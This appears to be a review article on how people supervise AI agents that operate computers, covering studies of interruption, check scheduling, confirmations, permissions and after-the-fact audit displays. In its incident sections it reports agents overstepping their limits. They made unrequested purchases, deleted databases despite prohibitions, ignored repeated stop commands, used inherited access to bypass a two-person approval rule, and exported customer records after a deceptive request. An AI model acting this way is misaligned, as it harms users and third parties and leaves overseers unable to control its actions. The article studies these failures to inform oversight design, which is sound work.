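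An agent's stated confidence may also mislead users about how reliable it is, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which calls for studies of whether estimates based on an agent's measured performance would work better. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), however, people learned over repeated trials to correct for an AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for one that was less accurate when it was more confident. Users can learn this only if they find out when the agent was wrong, and they may not discover a wrong departure date until the host expects them to leave a day early.

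## When do people step in, and how often should they have to check?

Participants in the Apple study could control the agent only with an interrupt button and a chat box, and many of them used the button. When Cheng and colleagues asked what other controls they would like, participants described ways to take over the mouse, go back a step, or send the agent down a different path.

### What participants did and asked for

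After interrupting the agent, users have to tell it what to do differently. When there was no yellow iPad mini, P18 wanted to drop the colour requirement. P12 would first say what they wanted and, if that failed, describe the steps more exactly. P17 wanted help giving these instructions, such as a chat box where pressing Enter starts a new step for the agent.

Taking over makes sense when doing a step is quicker than explaining it. P2 imagined doing the difficult part by hand, then pressing an "I'm done" button so the agent could work out what had happened and continue. P3 wanted the screen to dim, or change in some other obvious way, whenever control changed hands. With a real agent, handing control back is harder than taking over. The agent receives the new screen on its next pass, but the screen doesn't show why the user chose one home over another, so the agent may repeat its mistake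 on the next page.

Others wanted to go back without starting again. If the agent opened the wrong page, P17 wanted to return to the previous one and keep the progress so far. P10 wanted to see which path the agent hadn't taken, to know how far to back up. P20 suggested drawing all the options as a tree, with the agent's route marked, so the user could pick another branch and restart from there.

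Going back a page in a browser is easy, but it doesn't remove an item from the cart or unsend a message. A tree can show only the options the agent came across. The mock agent had no undo, so people could only say what they wanted, but some people in Yang and colleagues' replay study used a rollback button when they had one.

P17 also objected that the button is "definitely not enough" for someone who isn't watching the run. Taking over and going back aren't enough for that person either. Pu and colleagues found that people often look away. Someone who has looked away can step in only if they happen to return or the agent calls them back.

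### Four hundred tasks with a working agent

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded when people stepped in while using a real agent. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each did 20 web tasks with CowPilot, a Chrome extension running on GPT-4o. The extension highlights each action the agent proposes, and the user can let the agent go ahead, pause it or take over. Ten tasks, such as comparing the mileage of two used BMWs, were the same for everyone. Participants chose the other ten, and over half of those were searches for information.

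On the shared tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps per task and the user 1.6. On the tasks people chose, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. These averages imply about 500 user steps across the 400 tasks, which doesn't match the total of 1,476 that Guo and colleagues also report. Participants could try each task up to three times and choose which attempt to submit. If they submitted the ones that went well, the data understate how often people have to step in.

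Guo and colleagues found three main reasons for stepping in. One was agent error. The agent picked the wrong element, acted too early or got into a loop, and the user did a few steps by hand so that it could continue.

Another was a mismatch with the user's preferences. Sometimes the agent ignored a stated condition, such as keeping the shoes under $100. In other cases the user had left something out, like the brand of toothpaste, and only realised it mattered when they saw what the agent was doing. Checking the wording beforehand wouldn't reliably catch such an omission, because the user hadn't thought of it yet.

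The third reason people took over was difficult websites, with captchas, awkward menus or parts that failed to load. A human wizard has little trouble with these, so people in the Apple study were unlikely to take over for this reason. Some people also took over before anything had gone wrong, particularly if they had already repeated the task because of an error.

The researchers then calculated four numbers for each person: how often they stepped in, how many steps they took compared with the agent, how late in the task those steps came, and how often they gave control back. A clustering algorithm used these numbers to sort the 20 people into four groups.

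| Pattern | Steps in | When | Gives control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Seldom; usually finishes the task alone |
| Hands-on | Often, and does a lot | Fairly late | Some of the time |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | – |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and briefly | Earlier | Nearly always |

The algorithm produces as many groups as the researcher requests, so getting four groups doesn't show that there are four kinds of user. With 20 people, the groups also average only five members. But the patterns are useful for thinking about controls. For example, P2's "I'm done" button would help a collaborative user, but a takeover user would hardly ever press it.

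### Can software predict when someone will step in?

If an agent could predict when people would step in, it could pause at just those moments. Guo and colleagues trained two openly available models on 1,247 steps and tested them on another 251, leaving out the hands-off group. For each step, the model received the task history, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and chose whether to ask the user or continue.

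The better of the two, a version of Google's Gemma, was right on 85.3 percent of the test steps. A program that never asks the user would score the same, because people let most steps pass. The published rates imply that users stepped in at 37 of the 251 steps. They also imply that Gemma flagged 16 steps, eight of them correctly, and so missed 29 of the 37 interventions.

The abstract reports an improvement of 61.4 to 63.4 percent over the untrained models, though these figures are percentage points. The untrained Gemma did badly mainly because it asked the user at almost nine in ten steps, and most of Gemma's gain came from asking less often.

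Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and time to reason, caught 21 of the 37 interventions but flagged about 95 steps. A user would have had to answer four or five questions for each one that came at the right moment. Guo and colleagues prefer a timing score that gives points for a prediction at exactly the right step and subtracts points for earlier false alarms. The trained Gemma scored 0.303 out of 1 on this measure and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.293, a very small lead in a test with 37 interventions.

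They also trained separate models for the takeover, hands-on and collaborative groups. These generally did best on their own group, except for the takeover model, which had only 11 interventions to learn from.

The researchers added a predictor to CowPilot so that it asked the user only when an intervention seemed likely. Sixteen people tried it, and their ratings on six questions averaged 36.8 percent higher than those for the original extension. Agreement that the agent had saved them time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

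Only four of the 16 participants had used the original version, so most of the comparison is between different people. Nobody tested a version that paused just as rarely but at random moments, so participants may just have liked being interrupted less often. That would explain why a predictor that misses most interventions could still be popular.

### Calculating when to check

Another approach is to calculate which pauses save the most time. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, began by watching eight people do five tasks each with existing agents. Seven disliked being able to check only at the end. The agents' most common error was to record one action and perform another. For example, one agent logged a click on 4 July but selected 9 July on the screen.

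People dealt with errors in much the same way each time. They looked at the final screen to check the result. If it seemed wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to correct it and waited while the agent redid everything from that step on. Participants checked the result in all 40 runs, looked for an error in 35 and made a correction in 33.

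Zhou and colleagues turned this cycle into a model that minimises the expected time. They assume that a step is either right or wrong, that the user isn't very familiar with the task and has to read the steps in order, and that an error invalidates every step after it. They also assume that once the user has approved a step, all earlier steps are correct.

Let p be the chance that the agent gets a step right. C is the time needed to confirm a result, D the time to inspect one step during diagnosis, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo one step. Suppose the user has approved everything up to step i and will next check at step j. If the costs are the same at every step, the expected time from step i to the end of the task is:

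T(i, j) = C + P₀ × V(j) + Σ Pₘ × [(m − i) × D + F + (j − m + 1) × R + V(m − 1)]

The check always takes the user time C. The chance that every step since i was right is P₀ = p^(j − i). If they were all right, the expected time remaining is V(j), the shortest expected time from step j to the end.

The sum covers the runs with an error, where Pₘ is the chance that the first error is at step m. In that case, the user inspects m − i steps and explains the correction, the agent redoes steps m to j, and V(m − 1) is the time remaining from the last correct step. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the task, which takes the same time under any schedule. The algorithm finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step, where there is always a check.

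### An example with ten steps

Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 95 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent. The chance of an error-free run is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. The times below come from one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations: 10 seconds to confirm, 3 seconds to inspect a step and 10 seconds to redo one. F is left out because every error needs a correction, no matter when the user finds it.

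A redone step can fail again, so each step needs 0.05 ÷ 0.95 repairs on average, and ten steps need about 0.53. The checking schedule changes the size of the repairs but not their number. If the user checks only at the end, an error at step 1 means redoing ten steps and an error at step 10 means redoing one, so the average repair is 5.5 steps, or 55 seconds. Adding a check after step 5 reduces the average to three steps, and checking every step reduces it to one. Each repair also requires another check.

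| When the user checks | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 15.3 s | 7.5 s | 28.9 s | 51.7 s |
| After step 5 and at the end | 25.3 s | 4.4 s | 15.8 s | 45.5 s |
| After every step | 105.3 s | 1.6 s | 5.3 s | 112.1 s |

The midway check takes 10 seconds and saves about 16, so it is only slightly worthwhile. If confirming took longer than 16 seconds, it would be better to check only at the end. Someone writing an email could easily need that long to switch back and remember what the agent was doing. If each step were 99 percent reliable, the midway check would save only about three seconds, which is less than the time it takes.

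The result also depends on whether the agent's time counts. Redoing steps takes up the agent's time, and a user who is busy with something else may not mind. The user spends 23 seconds confirming and diagnosing with the end check, and 30 seconds with the midway schedule.

The model also assumes that a check always finds any error, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants often missed wrong answers. Participants missed an error in five of the 40 runs that Zhou and colleagues observed, and in three of those they had expected the agent to correct itself later. Redoing a step works only if the first attempt did no lasting harm, which isn't true of a payment.

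### Did the calculated checks save time?

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules in a replay study with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent, whose speed and errors the researchers had set in advance, in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. They did each kind of task twice, once with a check only at the end and once with checks on the calculated schedule.

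The calculated checks cut the average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle. When it came late, they added 4.5 percent, because there was little left to redo and the user had already spent time on the earlier checks. Each confirmation also took 38 percent less time on average, because participants had fewer steps to think about.

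The saving would probably be smaller in everyday use. The runs in the main comparison all seem to have contained an error, though each person also had one additional run without one. At the reliability rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had no error, and extra checks in those runs would only have added time. Zhou and colleagues tested checking every step only in simulations, not in the experiment. In those simulations, very frequent and very rare checks both took longer than their schedule.

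Thirty-nine of the 48 participants preferred the calculated checks, and 77 percent disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow. But they had no other work for the checks to disrupt, since between checks they could only look at a message saying that the agent was working.

Some participants also judged the need for checks by how easy a task seemed. They expected few checks in the shopping task because they found it trivial, although the agent was less reliable per step there than in the other two tasks. One participant compared the agent to a new employee whose work they would inspect closely until it had gone well a few times. The model can reproduce this by starting with low reliability estimates and raising them as steps succeed.

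### Errors that agents fix themselves

In Zhou and colleagues' model, an error stays until the user finds it. But Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Intervene?* that real agents fix some of their own errors. Two language models marked the errors in recordings of 1,259 agent runs, and three researchers checked every mark. The final set contained 1,403 errors. An error counted as recovered if the agent got past it without help, even if the agent later failed the task.

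Computer use agents recovered from 54.8 percent of errors in desktop and browser tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, and from 32.8 percent in a separate set of website tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the OSWorld tasks and three in the website tasks, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. In one run, the agent typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field on an airline's site. It recognised the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's site three steps later.

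The website tasks are closer to those in the Apple study but are weaker evidence. All the recordings came from one agent using GPT-5, and they had no screenshots, so the researchers may have missed errors that showed only on the page.

Newer models may need less help. On tasks where all three models tested on OSWorld made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4 percent of its errors, compared with 43.8 percent for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

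A midway check is less useful when the agent can fix its own errors. If the agent in the ten-step example fixed a third of its errors without losing any time, the midway check would save less than a second overall. If it fixed more than half, the check would take more time than it saved.

A user who sees the agent fix one mistake shouldn't assume that the run will end well. Agents completed 60 percent of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, but 18 percent of those in which they recovered from only some, which is no better than the 21 percent when they recovered from none.

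Agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76 percent of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5 percent of other later errors. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent can reuse what worked the first time. Some types of error may also be easy to fix, in which case an agent that recovered from one would be likely to recover from another of the same type even without reusing anything.

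They also built a program that predicts whether the agent will recover from an error. Depending on the model, the program identified 59 to 75 percent of the unresolved OSWorld errors. But it received the location of the error in advance, which a user watching the screen wouldn't have. The researchers didn't try intervening, so the results don't show how many of those runs a person could have saved.

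### Was it right to interrupt the looping agent?

In the Apple study, the user had to step in because the agent could not have found a yellow iPad mini by continuing to click. It needed a decision that only the user could make, and P18 made it by telling the agent to ignore the colour.

In other loops, the agent already has the information it needs. Duan and colleagues describe an agent that has found that one product is over budget and another meets every requirement, but keeps switching between the two pages before eventually picking the right one. Interrupting it would do little harm, but would take some of the user's attention for no benefit.

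A user can't always tell these cases apart from the cursor alone, but there is often a clue on the page, such as a list of colours without yellow. If there isn't, waiting a few steps is reasonable as long as the agent is only opening menus and the next click isn't hard to undo.

The recovery times give a rough idea of how long to wait. On websites, agents recovered from about a third of errors, and half of those recoveries took three steps or fewer. If an error is still there after three steps, the agent has about a one in five chance of fixing it. This figure covers all kinds of error, and the chance may be higher or lower for loops. Still, it suggests that a participant who gave the agent three more clicks and then pressed the button would usually have been right with a real agent too.

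## How do people react when the agent is about to spend money or contact someone?

A user can safely let a looping agent make a few more clicks, unless one of them would pay for a holiday home. In the Apple study, one group of participants told the agent to pay for a reservation. The other group wanted advice about a warranty, and the agent opened a customer-service chat.

### What participants wanted before the last click

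Cheng and colleagues report that participants consistently wanted the agent to get permission before it did anything irreversible. P2, who did the payment task, didn't want it to press the buy button "for something that's not cancellable" without asking first. Taken literally, this rule would let the agent book a home with free cancellation on its own, as long as it understood the cancellation terms.

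P5, who also did the payment task, didn't want to hear from the agent until the final click. The agent could log in, add a payment method and fill in everything else, then stop. This would avoid many interruptions, but the last page would be the only check on the whole run. If the agent chose the wrong dates ten steps earlier, the user would have to spot them there before completing the booking. Adding a payment method also carries some risk, because the site may keep the card details even if the user doesn't book.

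P11, who hadn't done the payment task, thought people wouldn't hesitate to let an agent pay for a pizza once it had worked correctly a few times, but might hesitate over something expensive.

A spending limit would not catch every unwanted purchase. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a journalist who asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. Although he had asked only for information, the agent bought a dozen for about $31 and charged his card. A pizza delivery costs roughly the same, so a limit that allowed one might well have allowed the eggs.

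In the shop, P19 found it "a bit scary" that the agent seemed about to make a voice call. P19 expected it to say that a specialist was available by live chat and ask whether this was a good time to connect. The script includes only a chat, so either a call option came up during the session or P19 misread what the agent was doing. The alarm makes sense either way, since a call would have P19 talking to a stranger at a moment the agent had chosen.

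### Why people wanted to handle social contact themselves

An absent user might leave low-risk decisions to the agent, but participants felt that when a task involves contacting other people, the agent should always hand control back and remind the user of the risks. If the user is away from the screen, the agent would have to stop and wait for them to return.

Cheng and colleagues say little about the reasons, except that an agent's actions can damage someone's social image. One likely reason is that the recipient treats the message as the user's own. If an agent writes to a host that the family "may" bring a dog, the host will think the family is being evasive. The user also knows things the agent doesn't, such as that an earlier question annoyed the host. A rude message is also harder to undo than a payment, which a shop can refund.

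When OpenClaw emailed a professor without asking, many of the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study liked the email but still objected to the agent sending it, because they wanted to decide for themselves whether to write.

If the agent waits for an absent user, the user may come back to an unsent question instead of an answer. The agent should ask before opening a live chat, as P19's suggested question would do, because once the chat is open, an employee may be waiting for a reply that nobody is there to type.

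Contacting a customer-service employee also carries fairly little social risk, because the employee's job is to answer questions from strangers and the user will probably never speak to them again. People who hesitate to let an agent do that would presumably hesitate more to let it message a landlord or a boss.

### Sorting actions by what they do

The distinction between monetary and social risk comes from *From Interaction to Impact* (2025), a study by Zhuohao Zhang and others of what happens when an agent operates mobile apps. It classifies the risks, unintended consequences and impacts of an agent's actions. Cheng and colleagues also took from it a list of user goals: retrieving information, navigating, configuring something, carrying out a transaction or communicating. They cite it for the point that some actions on a screen are irreversible.

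The table below applies these distinctions to three actions. The entries are an illustration and don't come from either paper.

| | Filling a basket | Paying for a home | Messaging the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user is trying to do | Configure an order | Carry out a transaction | Communicate |
| Monetary impact | None yet | The full price | None directly, though the host may turn the guest down |
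| Social impact | None | Small; the host now expects a guest | The host forms an opinion of the sender |
| Can the user undo it? | Yes, by removing the item | Only if the terms allow it | No, only follow it with a correction |
| What participants' remarks suggest | The agent does it alone | The agent asks at the last click | The agent hands over before any contact |

Adding items to a cart is harmless when payment is a separate step. The four unwanted croissants in Liang and colleagues' study cost nothing as long as they stayed in the cart. On a site where one click both chooses and buys an item, the same action spends money. An agent therefore can't rely on a fixed list of dangerous buttons and has to work out what a button will do on the current page.

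Some harmful actions involve neither a payment nor a message. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while testing what it could do with the booking system. When the user asked it to undo this, it couldn't give the person their place back. A rule that made the agent ask before every payment and every message would not have prevented this harm to someone who had nothing to do with the task.

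### Do people read what they confirm?

Participants wanted the agent to ask for permission, a safeguard the mock agent didn't have. Saying "always ask me" in an interview is easy and sounds responsible, but being asked protects users only if they consider the question.

In *When Friction Helps*, Chen, Lougaris and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of removing a confirmation step. Participants played Connect Four against a program on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger on which they couldn't take back a recorded move. In one version, they had to confirm each move in a pop-up from their digital wallet. The other version authorised every move automatically. The games were otherwise identical, and participants earned more if they won more.

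The 109 participants much preferred playing without the pop-up. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that they played better averaged 5.48 without it and 3.61 with it. They also felt less frustrated and less likely to make mistakes without it.

Players did worse without confirmation. Chen and colleagues based their main comparison on 39 people assigned to play both with and without confirmation, in a balanced order. These players won 9.5 percent of their games without confirmation and 21.2 percent with it. A program that scored each move from 0 to 1 gave them an average of 0.647 without confirmation and 0.698 with it.

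The difference in wins was barely statistically significant. If each person played two games of each kind, the difference was about nine games out of 78. An earlier group without a balanced schedule showed differences in the same direction, but only the difference in move quality was significant.

The pop-up seems to have helped partly by giving people a chance to change their minds. Thirty-five of the 109 participants cancelled a move and chose another, 66 times in total. The new move was better in 30 cases, equally good in 21 and worse in 15. Having to pause may also have helped, since most participants never switched moves.

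These figures also show why approval rates are hard to interpret. The analysis covered each person's first four games, about half of them with confirmation, and each game takes at least three moves from each player. Participants must therefore have seen at least about 650 pop-ups, and they switched to another move after no more than about one in ten. They did better with the pop-up than without it, so an approval rate of over 90 percent does not necessarily mean that people click without thinking.

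People might approve most requests out of habit, or because most requests are fine. To tell which, a researcher has to plant a bad request, such as a payment page with the wrong dates, and count how many people accept it. Neither Chen's group nor the Apple team did this.

The benefit may also not carry over to an agent. The players confirmed moves they had just picked, so they knew what they had intended. Someone who confirms an agent's booking has to compare it with a request they made several minutes earlier. There may be more mistakes to find, but they are harder to see, especially if the confirmation shows only "Pay now?" without the dates.

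Four games are too few to show how a new habit develops. However, everyone in the experiment had used a digital wallet before and had probably clicked through many similar pop-ups, so it is more impressive that the confirmation still helped.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues give other evidence that people stop paying attention. They cite earlier research in which people who were supposed to check automated recommendations came to accept them without much scrutiny, and the death of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. During 37 minutes of his last trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had grown used to a system that worked, and P11 would similarly relax the rules for payments after the agent had got the first few right. But the driver wasn't approving actions, and a single fatal accident can't show how common such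 inattention is.

An agent that asks often makes this worse, because users get used to saying yes before an important question comes up. Zhou and colleagues' schedule of checks doesn't cover payments. It seems best for the agent to ask before every payment but about little else, and to show what the user is buying, for which dates and on what terms.

### When the chance to stop the agent came too late

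In some cases, the user is never asked. Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures, as they stood in June 2026. They sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could count as several kinds. Sixty incidents involved "no timely intervention", meaning that the failure was visible but nobody had a real opportunity to stop it before it took effect.

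All 695 cases had already gone wrong and become public, so 60 out of 695 can't be read as the share of agent tasks in which people step in too late. The cases range from 2016 to 2026 and include chatbots, smart speakers and cars as well as agents that operate software. The researchers say their counts don't show how common each failure is in use.

The collection doesn't include every relevant incident in the databases either. The researchers checked a sample of 280 of the 2,775 entries their search had passed over and found 23 that should have been included. If that rate holds for all 2,775, the search missed around 230 incidents.

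The agent had high autonomy in 54 of the 60 cases, meaning it took the lead while people delegated, approved or observed, compared with about a third of cases in the whole collection. This could be because agents that do more between check-ins leave people less time to react. But most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, and the researchers acknowledge that differences between older and newer products, or in what journalists chose to report, may also contribute.

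In one of the 54 cases, a coding agent deleted a company's main database and all its backups in about nine seconds, so fast that even someone watching the screen could hardly have stopped it. In another, a financial firm's agent exported 45,000 customer records after someone tricked it with a request that sounded like routine administration. There was no approval step, and the export appeared in the log only after the data had gone. This case doesn't fit the category's definition very well, because nobody could see the failure until it was over.

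A user may also see the problem in time and still be unable to stop it. The researchers classify this separately as a failure of intervention. Their example is a director of AI alignment at Meta who watched OpenClaw start deleting her emails. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued, and by the time she reached her computer and shut it down, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. In the Apple study, the interrupt button always worked because the wizard obeyed it, so participants who found the button reassuring had no reason to ask whether a real agent would obey it.

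Wang, Zhu and colleagues also explain how an approval step can fail. An agent may skip it, or the developer may have left it out for the one operation that needed it. An agent can also take on the authority of the person who was supposed to be in control. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve such changes. It then took down a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours.

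Telling the agent not to do something is weaker still. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database although the founder had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The researchers note that a prohibition in a prompt is just one more instruction the model weighs against others. "Don't buy anything without asking" has the same weakness, but an agent without access to a card can't charge it.

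### What should the agent be able to reach?

Several participants in the Apple study saw an agent's access to applications and data as a risk in itself, regardless of what the agent did with it. P1 wanted agents to get users' consent before seeing particular applications or data, much as a phone app asks for access to contacts. P13 wanted to block access to some applications entirely, such as a health app.

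Participants also had views on when to approve the agent's access. P13 wanted to set general permissions at the start, with an explanation of when and why the agent would use each application. If an agent working in the browser suddenly needed the microphone, P12 wanted it to get separate approval before switching it on. P16 wanted to see on the screen which windows the agent could use and which were off limits.

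Wu, Yang and colleagues describe drawbacks to asking for data permissions either at setup or during the run in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. At setup, nobody knows exactly what data the agent will need, because it works this out during the task. Asking during the run avoids that problem, but a single flight booking may require a name, a date of birth and a card number, and a separate question about each would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

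The researchers propose that software should learn the user's preferences and answer for them. To find out whether people's decisions are predictable, they had 205 people train an imaginary personal assistant on a website by deciding what data it could share in areas such as health, finance and entertainment. Participants had been warned that some of the tools receiving the data might be malicious or request more than they needed.

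Participants often gave too much permission or too little. But the same person tended to decide similarly in similar situations, and often agreed with other participants. The prediction model uses both patterns by giving a language model examples of the user's earlier decisions and also using the choices of people with similar preferences.

The model predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent when it answered only where it was highly confident, which left some decisions unanswered. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, its accuracy was 66.9 percent, and a history of just one to four requests improved this by 10.8 percent.

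These results are less impressive than they sound. The published accuracy, precision and recall together imply that about 70 percent of the decisions went the same way, so a program that always gave the more common answer would have done no worse than the model did without a history. If the more common answer was to allow access, the full model would have allowed about 15 percent of the requests that users wanted to refuse.

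That may be acceptable for someone's taste in films, but not for their card number. The study also covers only access to data, so it doesn't show whether software could predict which payments or messages a user would approve, where a wrong guess would be harder to correct.

Another possibility is to interrupt the user only about the most sensitive data. *PrivWeb* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents an add-on for web agents that looks for private information on the page. If the information isn't very sensitive, the add-on lists it in a side panel, protects it by default and lets the agent continue. If it is highly sensitive, the add-on pauses the agent until the user allows or denies access.

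Fourteen people tried this on tasks that included travel and shopping. They thought their privacy was at less risk than with an agent that gave no notice and no control, and they didn't find the task more mentally demanding. This doesn't show that their privacy was actually safer, because the add-on can't ask about private information it fails to recognise. It recognised such information with an average accuracy of 75.4 percent, although it made no mistakes with some types, including addresses and health information.

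### Apple's new warnings on the Mac

Apple is adding controls to the Mac that closely resemble what P13 and P16 asked for. Until macOS 27.3, a single setting let an app read and send email, record the screen and control other apps. According to International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents*, the new version splits this setting in two and lets users choose which apps an automation tool can reach. For example, they could let an agent use Mail but not Messages, or make it ask each time it needs access. As of mid-November 2026, the update was still in testing, with a public release expected in December.

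The Mac also shows an indicator in the menu bar whenever one app uses this permission to control another. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026) reports that some early testers disliked the indicator because they couldn't dismiss it. One called it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved, such as tools for arranging windows. People who want to know what an agent is doing may still resent a constant reminder that a trusted program is running.

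Users can switch off the new warnings, and some of the additional control, with certain typed commands, according to *macOS 27.3* on the German site ifun.de. Apps that already have permission also keep it, so an agent given full access last year will still have it unless the user removes it in their settings.

The warnings also make rival agents harder to set up. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Tech Portal, turning on ChatGPT's computer use takes 14 steps in the test version, up from four. Apple says it is protecting its customers, while some AI companies and users suspect it of slowing down competitors. Apple is developing its own computer use agent, so both could be true. The 14 steps make it difficult to grant access by accident, but users go through them at setup, before they have a particular payment to consider, and some will just click until the agent works.

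These controls determine which apps an agent can use, but mostly don't limit what it does in them. An agent might need Mail only to find a booking reference, but with that access it could also email the host. Browser access presumably lets it both look at homes and pay for one. An operating system can enforce P13's wish to keep an agent out of a health app, but P5's wish for a pause before the final click still depends on the company that makes the agent.

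### Finding out afterwards what the agent did

Peng and Li (2026), in *What Did It Actually Do?*, found that people want help after an agent acts, as well as warnings and permission requests beforehand. They interviewed 16 people. Some had used OpenClaw or a similar agent, and others had only heard about such agents or considered using one. Most knew that add-ons called "skills" could be dangerous but couldn't explain what a skill could do. One had assumed that the agent would keep stopping to ask and was surprised that it might carry on after the first instruction.

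Interviewees worried about changes they would never notice, such as a background program that keeps running or a setting that stays altered after they delete the agent. One said a warning beforehand wasn't enough, because they also wanted to know what the agent had done and whether to undo any of it.

Peng and Li designed a display called AgentTrace to answer these questions. It shows a timeline of the run and everything the agent accessed or contacted, including files, passwords and people. For each action, it gives the reason and shows whether the user had approved it. A separate list shows the changes that remain after the run.

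Twelve other people then examined three invented runs, using both AgentTrace and an ordinary chat summary with a simple log. In one run, the agent completed its task but left a background process running.

| Measure | Summary and log | AgentTrace |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the run answered correctly | 61.3% | 84.7% |
| Risky actions identified, out of 5 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Quality of the plan for cleaning up, out of 4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
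| Confidence in judging safety, out of 7 | 3.1 | 5.4 |

With the summary, people often made vague plans, such as uninstalling the agent, but with AgentTrace they more often named the files and settings they would check.

Some of this improvement came from the test's design. The researchers asked about lasting changes, for instance, which AgentTrace lists. AgentTrace was also a mock-up showing invented runs, so its record was presumably complete and correct. A real agent's record can be wrong, as it was for the pizza order in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. Participants became much more confident with AgentTrace but still missed about one risky action in four.

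None of the runs involved a purchase or a message to another person. A record is useful in a different way for those actions. If the agent has booked the wrong dates, the user may still be able to cancel for free, but only if they check the record before the deadline. If the agent has written to the host, the record can at least show the user exactly what they need to explain.

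## Do reactions to a simulated agent hold for a real one?

Participants in the Apple study reacted to a colleague who moved a mouse in another room. They might have reacted differently to working software, depending on who they were, what the researchers asked them to do, and how closely the wizard resembled an agent. Other researchers have watched people use commercial agents or collected users' complaints about them, so several of the findings can be checked.

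### Colleagues who already knew about agents

Cheng and colleagues recruited internally because of company policy, and chose people who already knew something about agents. They acknowledge that internal recruitment favours "tech-savvy, well-educated, English-speaking" people, and that some participants may have given the answers they thought were expected.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, studied people with less experience. They recruited 31 people through social media and Prolific, a website where researchers find participants. Most of them used AI chatbots often, but none had used an agent. In an hour-long video call, each person did two of three tasks with OpenAI's Operator or with Manus, another commercial agent that can control a computer. The tasks were planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000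 on personal or professional development. Participants thought aloud, as in the Apple study, but the agent was real rather than simulated.

Operator repeatedly asked people to take over to sign in to Google Slides. Some thought they were being asked to make the slides themselves. One said, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me". P2's "I'm done" button relies on the user knowing what taking over is for, so the Apple study probably underestimates how much explanation this control needs.

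The newcomers also had trouble wording their requests. Some typed only the first step, planning to add the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long, detailed requests because they worried about what the agent would do with a short one. Shome and colleagues call this uncertainty "prompt gambling". It barely appears in the Apple findings, but P1's suggestion of an introductory screen showing how much detail a request needs deserves more weight than a single remark normally would.

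Participants may also have judged the agent more kindly because they worked for the same company as the researchers, who they believed had developed it. But Shome's participants, who were strangers to the researchers, also spoke well of both agents even when tasks failed, perhaps because agents were new to them. The agents' average scores on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, ranged from 69.8 to 90.6 across the six combinations of agent and task. The lowest was for Operator on the slides task, where it often got stuck. Praise from a first session is weak evidence in either study, and complaints are probably more informative.

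### A shop that some participants may have known well

Cheng and colleagues don't report how well the ten people in the shopping group knew apple.com. Employees who knew the products well would have noticed more easily when the agent guessed. Someone who had never heard of the Apple TV streaming service might not realise that the agent had made a choice, and someone unfamiliar with the warranties might not notice the wrong one. The shopping sessions therefore probably overstate how readily ordinary customers would notice guesses and silent errors, and understate how much they would need explanations.

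### People who were asked to watch

Thinking aloud probably made the Apple participants look like better supervisors than they are. Shome's participants also thought aloud, yet many of them missed failures that happened in front of them.

Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people didn't notice that anything had gone wrong. One said afterwards, "I didn't realize it was failing". Others blamed their computer's security settings or themselves.

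The Apple study probably overstates how readily people interrupt a stuck agent. A frozen screen looks much like a slow one, but the wizard's loop was easier to recognise because the cursor kept moving and the page showed that there was no yellow iPad mini.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people supervise an agent on pages designed to mislead. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make, such as a consent box that is already ticked. The researchers built 16 mock websites for shopping, social media and video, each with one dark pattern. Twenty-two people did eight tasks themselves and supervised recordings of Operator doing the other eight. They could pause a recording, allow it to continue, or skip it if they disagreed with the agent.

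People avoided the dark pattern more often when supervising in ten of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. (The text of the paper counts the four ties as improvements.) But supervision can't take all the credit. When the researchers tested Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the dark patterns without help and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five are the better test of human judgement:

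| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| A setting chosen in advance | 33% | 80% |
| A confusingly worded question about sharing data | 46% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal information | 25% | 50% |
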